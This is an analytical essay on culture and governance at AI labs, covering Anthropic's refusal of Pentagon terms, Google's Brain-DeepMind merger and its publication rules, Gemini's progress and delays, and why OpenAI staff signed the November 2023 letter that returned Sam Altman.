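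Google's managers didn't give way and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. In its public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google described itself as part of a "broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies that support national security.

Neither the employees' values nor the company's decision is a reliable guide to the other. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. If many researchers at all three companies share these values, the labs' different decisions probably depend more on who makes them than on what the staff believe.

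But the protesters may not be typical. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so even 1,000 signatures would come from less than 1 percent of them. The rest did not necessarily approve of the deal. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of it because Google never clearly told them about it.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025. Google gave way to its employees in 2018 but not in 2026, and a change of leader does not explain the difference, because Pichai was chief executive both times.

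Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Layoffs had also weakened workers' bargaining power. These structural changes could have made protest less effective even if as many employees objected as before. Opposition may also have shrunk, since the 2018 petition had far more signatures, but the drop could instead mean that fewer objectors were asked to sign because organizing had become harder.

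### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic's governance gave its leaders unusual protection from outside investors, which helped make its refusal possible. But that protection is not enough to explain why Anthropic alone refused, because outside investors could not have forced Google or OpenAI to sign. Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board.

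Money doesn't explain the difference between the labs well either. Anthropic's 2025 agreement ran for two years and was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. But OpenAI and Google had agreements of the same size and could also have managed without them.

The threatened designation could cost Anthropic much more than losing the contract. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures stood. Its expected loss was probably smaller, because a company that is suing has a reason to make its losses look large and Anthropic believed the measures were illegal. But even if it expected to lose $4 billion and saw only a one-in-four chance that the measures would stand, its expected loss would be $1 billion, ten times the yearly value of the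 contract. Hegseth had announced the threat three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew about this risk when it refused, which makes the refusal fairly strong evidence of conviction.

Anthropic may have expected to recover some of that money through its reputation. Signing would have damaged its image as the careful lab. OpenAI's experience suggests that signing also carried a commercial risk. Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal, and that Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity.

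However, Anthropic had included both bans in its terms for the Pentagon from the start, before there was an audience for them. Amodei defended them in private emails for weeks before the dispute reached the press, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A quiet departure would have kept Anthropic's principles intact but brought it much less attention. The brand may be a better explanation for the company's decision to argue its case in public than for the limits themselves.

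Anthropic may also have feared losing staff. At least one senior employee left OpenAI over its deal, and Anthropic recruits people who worry about the dangers of AI. If its leaders refused because they expected resignations, then culture affected the decision through the staff's shared values, even if the leaders cared only about keeping their engineers. Google signed despite protests, so this explanation holds only if Anthropic's staff were more united, harder to replace or more willing to leave than Google's.

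Finally, Amodei may simply have believed in the limits. He handled the negotiations himself, and in January he published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. He and his company opposed mass surveillance because they thought it violated fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable. The DeepMind researcher agreed that such models were not yet suited to run weapons directly, so Google could have made the same technical argument. It signed anyway, which suggests that the companies differed less in their knowledge of the technology than in how much risk they would accept from it.

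Amodei's convictions are the simplest explanation of the refusal, but the company's culture may also have contributed. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A different chief executive might also have refused if employees share that view and would have resisted any leader who signed. But if they would have accepted whatever Amodei decided, the refusal depended on him. We could only tell which is true by seeing how Anthropic responded to a similar demand under another leader.

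## Google Brain and DeepMind before and after the 2023 merger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have different owners and boards, which could explain almost any difference in how they behave. Comparing Google Brain with DeepMind keeps the owner the same. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it had two leading AI labs that organized their research differently, and in April 2023 it merged them under one chief.

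### Two labs with one owner

Google told potential recruits that members of the Brain team "set their own research agenda" and published regularly at the top academic conferences. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), written by an employee whom Google laid off in January 2023, describes Brain's culture as "freewheeling, bottom-up, researcher-centric". The writer's team had used machine learning to study smell, which had no obvious place in Google's business.

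Brain's freedom came partly from its incentives. For some time, researchers' promotions depended partly on whether outside scientists recognized their work, which gave them a reason to choose questions that interested academics and to publish the answers.

DeepMind had a reputation for the opposite approach, in which leaders set the goals and moved staff to the most promising teams. The former Brain employee, an outsider to DeepMind, also called its culture top-down. But DeepMind published openly. It produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures from the start-up Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. The labs apparently differed more in who chose the research than in whether they published it.

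Google owned both Brain and DeepMind but treated them quite differently, so having the same owner did not make the two labs work the same way.

| | Google Brain | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A team inside Google Research | A separate unit of Alphabet with its own chief executive |
| Main site | Mountain View, California, with smaller groups in seven other cities | London |
| Finances | Part of Google | Its own accounts, with income from services it sold to the rest of Alphabet |
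| Compute | Google's own infrastructure | Too little for large-scale work, by Hassabis's account |

Hassabis made his remarks about compute in a podcast interview, which The Next Web summarized in *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Pay is harder to compare. Both labs paid far more than universities did, but they may have rewarded different things.

DeepMind's leaders also tried to leave Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward making the lab independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let the lab go, but Google kept it. This account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). It suggests that Google's structure did not create the founders' ambitions,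 since they wanted a different structure.

Structure alone could explain both styles. A founder who runs a lab from one city can direct everyone's work more easily than a manager whose researchers are in eight cities and need outside recognition to get promoted. But Google could have managed Brain more tightly and for years chose not to. The former employee thinks Google put Jeff Dean in charge of research because he shared the researchers' ideals, and that ordinary business managers would have prevented the breakthroughs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that one owner can tolerate two ways of working, but weaker evidence that culture caused the difference.

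### What changed in April 2023

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In the same note, which Google published, he also promised safer and more responsible development. Hassabis would lead work on the most capable general models. Dean would report to Pichai as chief scientist for both the new unit and what remained of Google Research. Dean's first project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, which became Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

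Former DeepMind managers held most of the authority over research. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, now reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran, according to a note from Hassabis that Google DeepMind published. Kavukcuoglu also led a new Scientific Board, with members from across the merged groups, to oversee research direction. The arrangement resembled Weber and Camerer's experiment, in which a member of the acquiring firm managed the merged group. But Weber and Camerer kept pay and the task almost constant, while Google changed nearly everything at about the same time.

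| Part of the earlier equation | What changed around the merger |
|---|---|
| Culture (C) | Researchers used to choosing projects joined a lab used to direction from above |
| Structure (S) | One chief, new reporting lines and a mandate to build products |
| People (P) | Layoffs shortly before the merger, then new hires and departures |
| Resources (R) | Pooled compute and much higher spending |

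Competition affected all four. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis later said that even Google did not have enough compute for two separate efforts, according to Fortune (2026). If so, Google might have pooled its chips even if the two labs had shared the same culture.

Brain was also changing before the merger. The former employee drafted most of the Modern Descartes essay in December 2022 and wrote that managers were already reducing researchers' freedom. The essay attributed this to a weaker economy, stronger competitors, and managers who now felt they understood machine learning well enough to direct it. Some of the differences between Brain in its freest years and Google DeepMind in 2025 therefore began before the merger, so comparing the two directly would overstate the merger's effect.

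The merger happened in stages. In April 2024 Google moved every team still building AI models in Google Research to Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would put the work that needed the most compute in one place. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research moved too, so that they would be closer to the people building the models.

Hassabis did not control how Google released its AI products until later that year. The Information called this a mistake in the original merger, which Pichai corrected by moving the team behind the Gemini chatbot from the search and advertising division to Google DeepMind. So the unit had a mandate to help Google's products for more than a year before it controlled the main one. If former Brain and DeepMind researchers worked more alike by 2025, it would be hard to know which of these steps was responsible.

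### What persistence and convergence would look like

Groups from Brain and DeepMind should still work differently under common management if culture persists, and become alike if structure dominates. Telling which happened requires evidence of how each group works, because an average for the whole unit can hide differences between them.

Suppose Brain published 90 percent of its finished papers within six months and DeepMind published 70 percent, and the merged unit then tightened its rules. In one case, both groups fall to 50 percent and the difference between them disappears. In the other, former Brain researchers publish 60 percent because they push harder for approval, former DeepMind researchers publish 40 percent, and the 20-point difference remains. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate falls from 80 to 50 percent in both cases, so news reports about the unit as a whole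 would be the same.

Combining two cultures also takes time, because people keep old habits after their managers change. The sociologists Carroll and Harrison simulated how fast cultures combine after an acquisition, modeling how people absorb an organization's culture as staff join and leave. In the simulations, the cultures combined more slowly when the organization was growing and faster when it was shrinking. They also combined faster when the acquiring firm was much larger than the firm it bought.

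A much simpler invented example shows how growth can have this effect. A merged lab starts with 1,000 people who all have old habits, and each year a fifth of those who don't yet work in the common way adopt it. With no hiring or departures, 49 percent work the common way after three years. If the lab also hires 200 people a year who bring habits from elsewhere, the figure is only 38 percent. If it hires nobody and loses 100 people a year who still have their old habits, the figure is 62 percent. The adoption rate among those who stay is the same in all three cases.

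Carroll and Harrison found that merged firms regained their cultural strength more slowly if they were growing or shrinking than if their size stayed constant. Google DeepMind took in several new groups of staff after 2023, so the simulations predict slow integration. Differences between former Brain and DeepMind groups could last for years even if no one was strongly attached to the old ways, which would make their survival weaker evidence for culture's power than it seems.

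Carroll and Harrison's result about relative size is harder to apply because it is unclear who acquired whom. In terms of leadership, DeepMind took over Brain, which was large enough to keep its own habits for some time. But Google, as the owner, absorbed DeepMind and was vastly larger, which would predict quick integration on Google's terms. Their results also come from a simulation and depend on their assumptions about how people learn a culture, so they offer a prediction to check against Google's experience, not evidence about Google.

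### Who could publish, and when

The best first-hand account by a former Brain researcher is *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit AI models, joined Brain in 2018 and left for Anthropic in March 2025. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder than when he joined. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and said that his colleagues and direct managers had supported him. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should not read like press releases or legal documents, and he wrote that the leaders did not share these beliefs.

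Carlini had kept publishing only because he was willing to "force my way through", whatever the rules were. This may be a Brain habit that survived under new management. He eventually left, which shows how such a habit can also disappear. When the people who resist a rule most strongly leave, the two groups look more alike even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

But Carlini is one person, with unusual standing in his field, and he did not compare former Brain teams with former DeepMind teams. He also measured the change from 2018, so some of it may have happened before the merger.

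A few weeks after he left, the Financial Times described stricter rules for the whole unit, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported the newspaper's finding that extra vetting and bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) that Google considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017.

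Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed more serious claims from researchers, who said that papers were less likely to appear if they made Google's models look bad and that the lab had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that its rules saved researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. But a lab could publish that many and still hold back the few that matter most to its rivals.

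DeepMind, like Brain, had a tradition of open research, and *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) noted that the reported rules broke with it. If two labs that both valued publishing became more secretive together, a pressure they shared is a more likely cause than DeepMind's controlling culture replacing Brain's open one.

The former Brain employee had explained why this might happen. Google published research partly because it gained whenever the field advanced, since few other companies could put a new technique in front of a billion users. Suppose publishing a method costs Google $10 million in lost secrecy but adds $100 million to the value of the industry, and Google captures a fifth of that. Google ends up $10 million better off. Now suppose a rival can use the method to take $30 million of business from Google. Publishing then leaves Google $20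 million worse off, even if its researchers believe in openness as much as before. The former employee concluded in the essay that OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft had created such a rival, and that this reason for publishing was "almost certainly dead".

That prediction is good evidence for the structural explanation, because it came about two years before the Financial Times report and relied on incentives rather than anyone's culture. Carlini's complaint can also be true, since leaders who cared more about open science might have exempted security research, where secrecy brings less commercial advantage. Anthropic assured him that it treated safety as research to share and its best models as products to keep private, though he acknowledged that he had received special treatment.

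Google Research could provide a comparison, because part of it stayed outside the merged unit under another manager, James Manyika. If both units tightened their publication rules at the same time and for similar papers, the cause was probably a pressure on all of Google. If only Google DeepMind did, its own leaders would be a more plausible cause. The comparison would be rough, because the teams that built large models, which had the most commercially valuable papers, left Google Research in 2024.

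### Deadlines, authors and safety reports

Product deadlines caused friction, as the former Brain employee had expected. The Modern Descartes essay predicted that DeepMind's top-down culture would clash with Brain's bottom-up one, and that the turbulence would cancel out any efficiency gains. Bloomberg Businessweek talked to about two dozen Google employees for a June 2024 report on the merged unit. Some researchers resented having to follow guidelines they felt management had imposed, and two people said the pressure was causing fatigue, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

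These complaints fit the prediction, but they could have arisen without a culture clash. Researchers who came from DeepMind also had reason to object. Sifted quoted a remark that the early premise was "you'd only be researching", without having to make money. A product mandate could annoy both groups equally. To show a culture clash, you would need to know whether people from Brain objected more than people from DeepMind who did similar work to the same deadlines.

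Author lists could help to show whether the groups started working together. A researcher could use papers from 2021 and 2022 to identify each author's lab, then count how often former Brain and DeepMind staff wrote papers together in small teams after the merger. Papers with long author lists would be less informative, because a report on Gemini may credit hundreds of people who never worked together directly. A rise in joint papers would not prove that the groups had adopted the same habits, since a manager might have assigned people from both labs to the same project. Joint papers on topics the authors chose themselves would be a stronger sign of cultural change.

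Safety reporting doesn't allow a comparison of the former labs either, but it shows how the merged unit behaved under commercial pressure. At a summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a simplified six-page card, according to Fortune (2025). Google had called the release a preview, although the model was already open to the public.

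Google had moved its Responsible AI teams closer to the model builders the year before, partly to create clearer accountability, but the report still came out after the model. The delay could be explained by a hurried culture or by an ordinary product deadline that the safety staff had no power to move. To judge between these explanations, one would have to know whether anyone asked to postpone the release and what happened to the request.

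An employee's location is an unreliable guide to their former lab, though some people assume that London staff came from DeepMind and Mountain View staff from Brain. Brain had a London group before the merger, and Kavukcuoglu, who spent his career at DeepMind, now works in Mountain View. The offices are also subject to different labor laws, so London staff's attempt to form a union may reflect British law as well as DeepMind's older culture.

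### Gemini's recovery and the delays

By late 2025 the merger looked like a success. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had topped LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI declared a code red of its own. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users by the end of the year.

Hassabis gave culture some of the credit for Gemini's improvement, saying the lab had to recover its "startup or entrepreneurial roots" and release products quickly. In the same interview, he also mentioned the compute DeepMind had lacked and the talent Google had brought together from across the company. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to The Next Web, and Pichai paid heavily to hire and keep researchers. The merged unit had also largely narrowed its work to models that could compete with OpenAI's,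 whereas DeepMind had spent years on problems such as protein folding. Any of these could have improved Gemini without a change in how colleagues treated one another.

Crediting the merger with Google's recovery requires knowing what Google would have achieved without it. With the same money, Google might have kept two labs and given all its spare chips to whichever had the better model. If that would have produced a model as good as Gemini 3 six months earlier, the merger delayed Google by six months, even though Gemini improved after it. If two separate labs would have needed a year longer, the merger saved a year. The observed recovery is the same in both cases. Gemini's success therefore does not disprove the former Brain employee's prediction that turbulence would cancel out the gains from merging, since extra money could have hidden the loss.

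Then Google fell behind again. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but it missed that date and another in July, and still had not released the model in August. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest available model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

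Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had given coding too little priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were improving agents that write software. Staff also described burnout from 60-hour weeks, and well-funded rivals had hired away prominent researchers. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on it.

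The merger alone can't explain both the recovery and the delays. Google DeepMind had the same chief executive, the same owner and largely the same staff when Gemini 3 took the lead in November 2025 and when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its release dates the next summer. Something else must have changed, even if only its competitors. Leaderboard rank depends on other labs' progress too, so Google could improve steadily and still fall.

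Culture could still have affected how Google dealt with the change. A lab that takes its goals from the top may move quickly toward the right goal but be slow to notice that it has the wrong one. At the old Brain, a few researchers might have begun working on coding agents without waiting for permission. But according to the Modern Descartes essay, many people left Brain because they felt Google was failing to turn important research into products. The freedom to start such work might have led to a better coding model sooner, or to an excellent paper that another company used.

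The merged unit also looks like a steady success if judged by its users, though a serious failure if judged by coding tests. The Gemini app grew to more than 950 million monthly users while Google was missing its deadlines. Google can put AI into products that billions of people already use, which may matter more to its business than having the best model.

### New leaders in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, frontier research and the app, according to the memos in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Dean left Google after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with his long-time colleague Sanjay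 Ghemawat, and Google is a founding investor.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the two departures from these posts were unconnected and did not attribute them to the delays. Hassabis wrote that he wanted more time for the big picture. Pichai's memo mentioned the need to speed up and to focus on areas where Google had to improve. The delays may have influenced the decision, but the timing does not prove it, and Pichai said he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time.

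Three engineers on staff told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend, and another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

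Both sides can point to facts. The person in daily charge now works at Google's headquarters and doesn't have the title of chief executive. Hassabis wrote in his memo that the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his team "for a while", so part of the transfer had happened before August. But Hassabis had already been speaking to Pichai every day, and the lab had not been independent of Google's plans for years. The anonymous engineers may also be among the more discontented staff. Later decisions would be better evidence than titles. If Google's headquarters began to overrule the London office on hiring, compute or what to publish, the engineers would be right whatever the formal structure.

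The change is also hard to describe as a victory for either of the old cultures. It favored California in location but DeepMind in background, because Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for 13 years and Dean, the person most closely associated with Brain's way of working, had gone. In a farewell memo, Hassabis thanked staff for a "unique culture" at the merged lab, but the memo is weak evidence of whether they shared one.

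A change of leader under the same owner, with mostly the same staff, can help show whether the previous leader's views mattered, for instance if the publication rules become looser. The change to Kavukcuoglu is a weak test of this because he had helped run the lab since the merger and probably had a part in its existing rules. Carlini criticized DeepMind's leadership as a whole, which included Kavukcuoglu.

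The success or failure of Gemini 4 would not be much of a test either, because work on the model began while Hassabis was still chief executive. Nolan reported that Google had said before the reshuffle that it was already training the model.

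## Why OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter

Google's executives decided who would run their merged lab, and the researchers had to accept the decision. OpenAI's staff refused to accept their board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of them signed the same letter, and he was back within five days. They may have signed for several reasons, which have different implications for what the letter shows about culture.

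### From the dismissal to the return

The directors voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and announced the dismissal the next day. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023) and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company a few hours later. Two leading researchers on OpenAI's models, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also quit, according to SemiAnalysis.

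On Saturday night most employees publicly backed Altman and Brockman. Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the board, but on Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. The letter spread through OpenAI on Monday, 20 November. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed it, according to people with direct knowledge cited by The Irish Times.

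OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had approved the firing resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Bret Taylor became board chair. At the end of the month, Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilizing the company, finding more directors and improving governance.

### What the signatories wrote

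The signatories objected mainly to how the directors had acted. In the text that Neowin reproduced, they complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They wanted every director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". They warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and two sentences later wrote that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met these demands.

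In the letter, OpenAI's staff did not praise Altman or deny that he had misled the board, so an employee could sign without trusting him. They mentioned the mission four times and never mentioned their shares, but anyone trying to persuade a nonprofit's directors would appeal to its mission, whatever their own motive.

### Loyalty to Altman and to the mission

The best evidence of loyalty comes from the people who resigned before Microsoft had promised anyone a job. They could not know that hundreds of colleagues would soon threaten to do the same. But they were few and senior, and they could expect good offers elsewhere or a place in whatever Altman did next.

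Some of the employees who signed later were in the United States on work visas, which they could lose if they had to quit. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, took this as a sign of their loyalty to Altman. That evidence is weaker because refusing to sign was also risky, as employees on visas would have been in trouble if they had stayed and OpenAI had collapsed. They also had alternatives, since the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered jobs to OpenAI employees whose visas were in danger (Fortune, 2023).

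Loyalty to the mission is harder to assess because the directors claimed it too. According to the letter, they told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors, confirmed under oath in October 2025 that Helen Toner had said something like this. He recalled that the executives had just told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

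OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and in principle another organization could achieve that. Sutskever testified that the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. An employee who thought OpenAI was more careful than whoever would replace it had a reason to sign the letter and save the company. A director could have cared equally about safety but had a reason to let OpenAI fail, if they thought its replacement would be more careful.

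### An unexplained decision

The directors told the staff almost nothing about why they had fired Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Nadella testified that he, too, "never got clarity" about the lack of candor behind the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

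Nadella was speaking in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where testimony detailed the directors' reasons for removing Altman. Toner testified by video that there had been no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (The Star, 2026) reports that the memo was 52 pages long and that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

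Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter even though they knew the case against Altman, which suggests that people did not sign mainly because they were unaware of it. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had given him most of the screenshots in it. Murati was the first to sign, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

But most employees had never seen the memo, and some might have reacted differently if the directors had published it on the Friday. These employees could plausibly have signed because they were angry at the board's silence, without any special devotion to Altman. Staff at an ordinary company might also be angry if the board dismissed a successful chief executive and wouldn't say what he had done.

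### What an employee stood to lose

OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares when the board fired Altman. Because the company was private, they could not sell on a stock exchange and depended on a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The investment firm Thrive Capital was in the final stages of leading one that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor). By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected a lower price or no sale at all. On Monday, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman and noted that the investors had not yet wired the money.

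Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, since former employees and other investors could sell too.

Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report that salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years. To see what one person had at stake, suppose an engineer is halfway through those four years. She has already earned, or vested, $1 million of shares and will earn another $1 million if she stays. She plans to sell $400,000 of her vested shares in the tender offer.

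| What happens | Cash from the sale | Vested shares she still holds | Shares she has yet to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1 million |
| OpenAI survives without him at half the valuation, with no sale | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI collapses and she joins Microsoft | $0 | $0 | Whatever Microsoft agrees to pay |

Counting only what she has already earned, she loses $500,000, or 20 months' salary, in the second outcome compared with the first, and $1 million in the third.

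An OpenAI employee with vested shares stood to gain much less from her own signature than from the letter as a whole. Suppose her shares would be worth $1 million if Altman returned, and nothing if he stayed away and OpenAI collapsed. If the letter raised the chance of his return from 30 to 80 percent, the expected value of her shares rose from $300,000 to $800,000. But if her name added only a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, signing gained her just $1,000. Her financial reason to sign was therefore much weaker than her reason to hope that her colleagues would, but it could still have been enough, because signing took almost no effort.

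Some employees admitted that money mattered. One told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). This is a candid account, but it comes from one anonymous person. Most of the staff had reason to sign whether they wanted the money or wanted to save the company, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered more.

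Sutskever's case is more informative, because for a few days his financial interest seemed to conflict with his judgment of Altman. He voted to fire Altman although he held shares in OpenAI, and he testified in 2025 that he had not been worried about losing them. Money may not have guided him, or he may not have realized when he voted that his shares were at risk, since he also testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the firing.

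### Microsoft's promise of jobs

Few of the signatories seem to have wanted the jobs Microsoft had promised them. A current employee quoted by DailyAI called Microsoft "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies, and another said they had all left big corporations "to move fast and build exciting things". A former employee described the threat to leave as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

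The offer was also less firm than the letter implied. Sohail reports that Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match OpenAI's pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for the equity they would lose. Hundreds of Microsoft employees were reportedly furious about the promise because the company had laid off more than 10,000 people and frozen salaries that year.

The Microsoft jobs made the staff's threat to resign believable and gave them somewhere to go if the board refused, but they were probably not what the signatories wanted. Without a new employer, the 700 people threatening to resign would have risked their salaries as well as their shares. Microsoft had its own reasons for offering the jobs. Nadella testified that he worried employees would leave en masse, and that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

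The people who signed the 2023 letter threatened to resign but never had to, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the resignations of those who followed Dario Amodei out of OpenAI in 2020. The signatories kept their jobs, and the tender offer resumed as soon as Altman returned.

### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and that he felt he had put his life into the company. His loyalty did not extend to its chief executive, whose conduct he still considered "not conducive to any grand goal". Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, so he had a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, but little to gain from criticizing its chief executive.

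Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had a similar fear. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she signed because she thought that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She also testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products during her years there. Some of her criticism concerns events after the letter, and Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had to explain why she had once supported the man they were suing. Her explanation is still plausible, and it means that someone could have signed out of concern for safety, without any affection for Altman or interest in the share sale.

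Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" in this period, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The Irish Times reported that by Monday some of OpenAI's customers were approaching Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was" if the people behind its products left.

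But much of the danger came from the staff's own threat. OpenAI still had its models and computing power, and it would collapse mainly if its employees walked out. Each employee therefore had to guess what the others would do. An employee who expected everyone to stay could keep working under Shear and lose little, while one who expected everyone to leave would want to leave too, or at least to bring Altman back. People's first impulses can settle which outcome occurs, as in Kets's model of a shared project. By Monday, the Saturday night messages of support and the early resignations had given the staff a good idea of what their colleagues would do. If the weekend had begun more quietly, the same people might have stayed under Shear, even with the same shares and values.

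### Pressure from colleagues

Some employees felt pressured to sign, according to the Business Insider report that Sohail relays. Staff also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position, The Irish Times reported. Neither account shows how many people signed against their judgment.

Pressure to sign can be cultural or structural. An engineer who signs because her teammates would think less of her if she refused is following a norm, which is part of OpenAI's culture. If she signs because Altman may soon be her boss again and could hold it against her if she didn't, she is responding to his power over her career. The executives signed too, so a junior employee could have felt both kinds of pressure.

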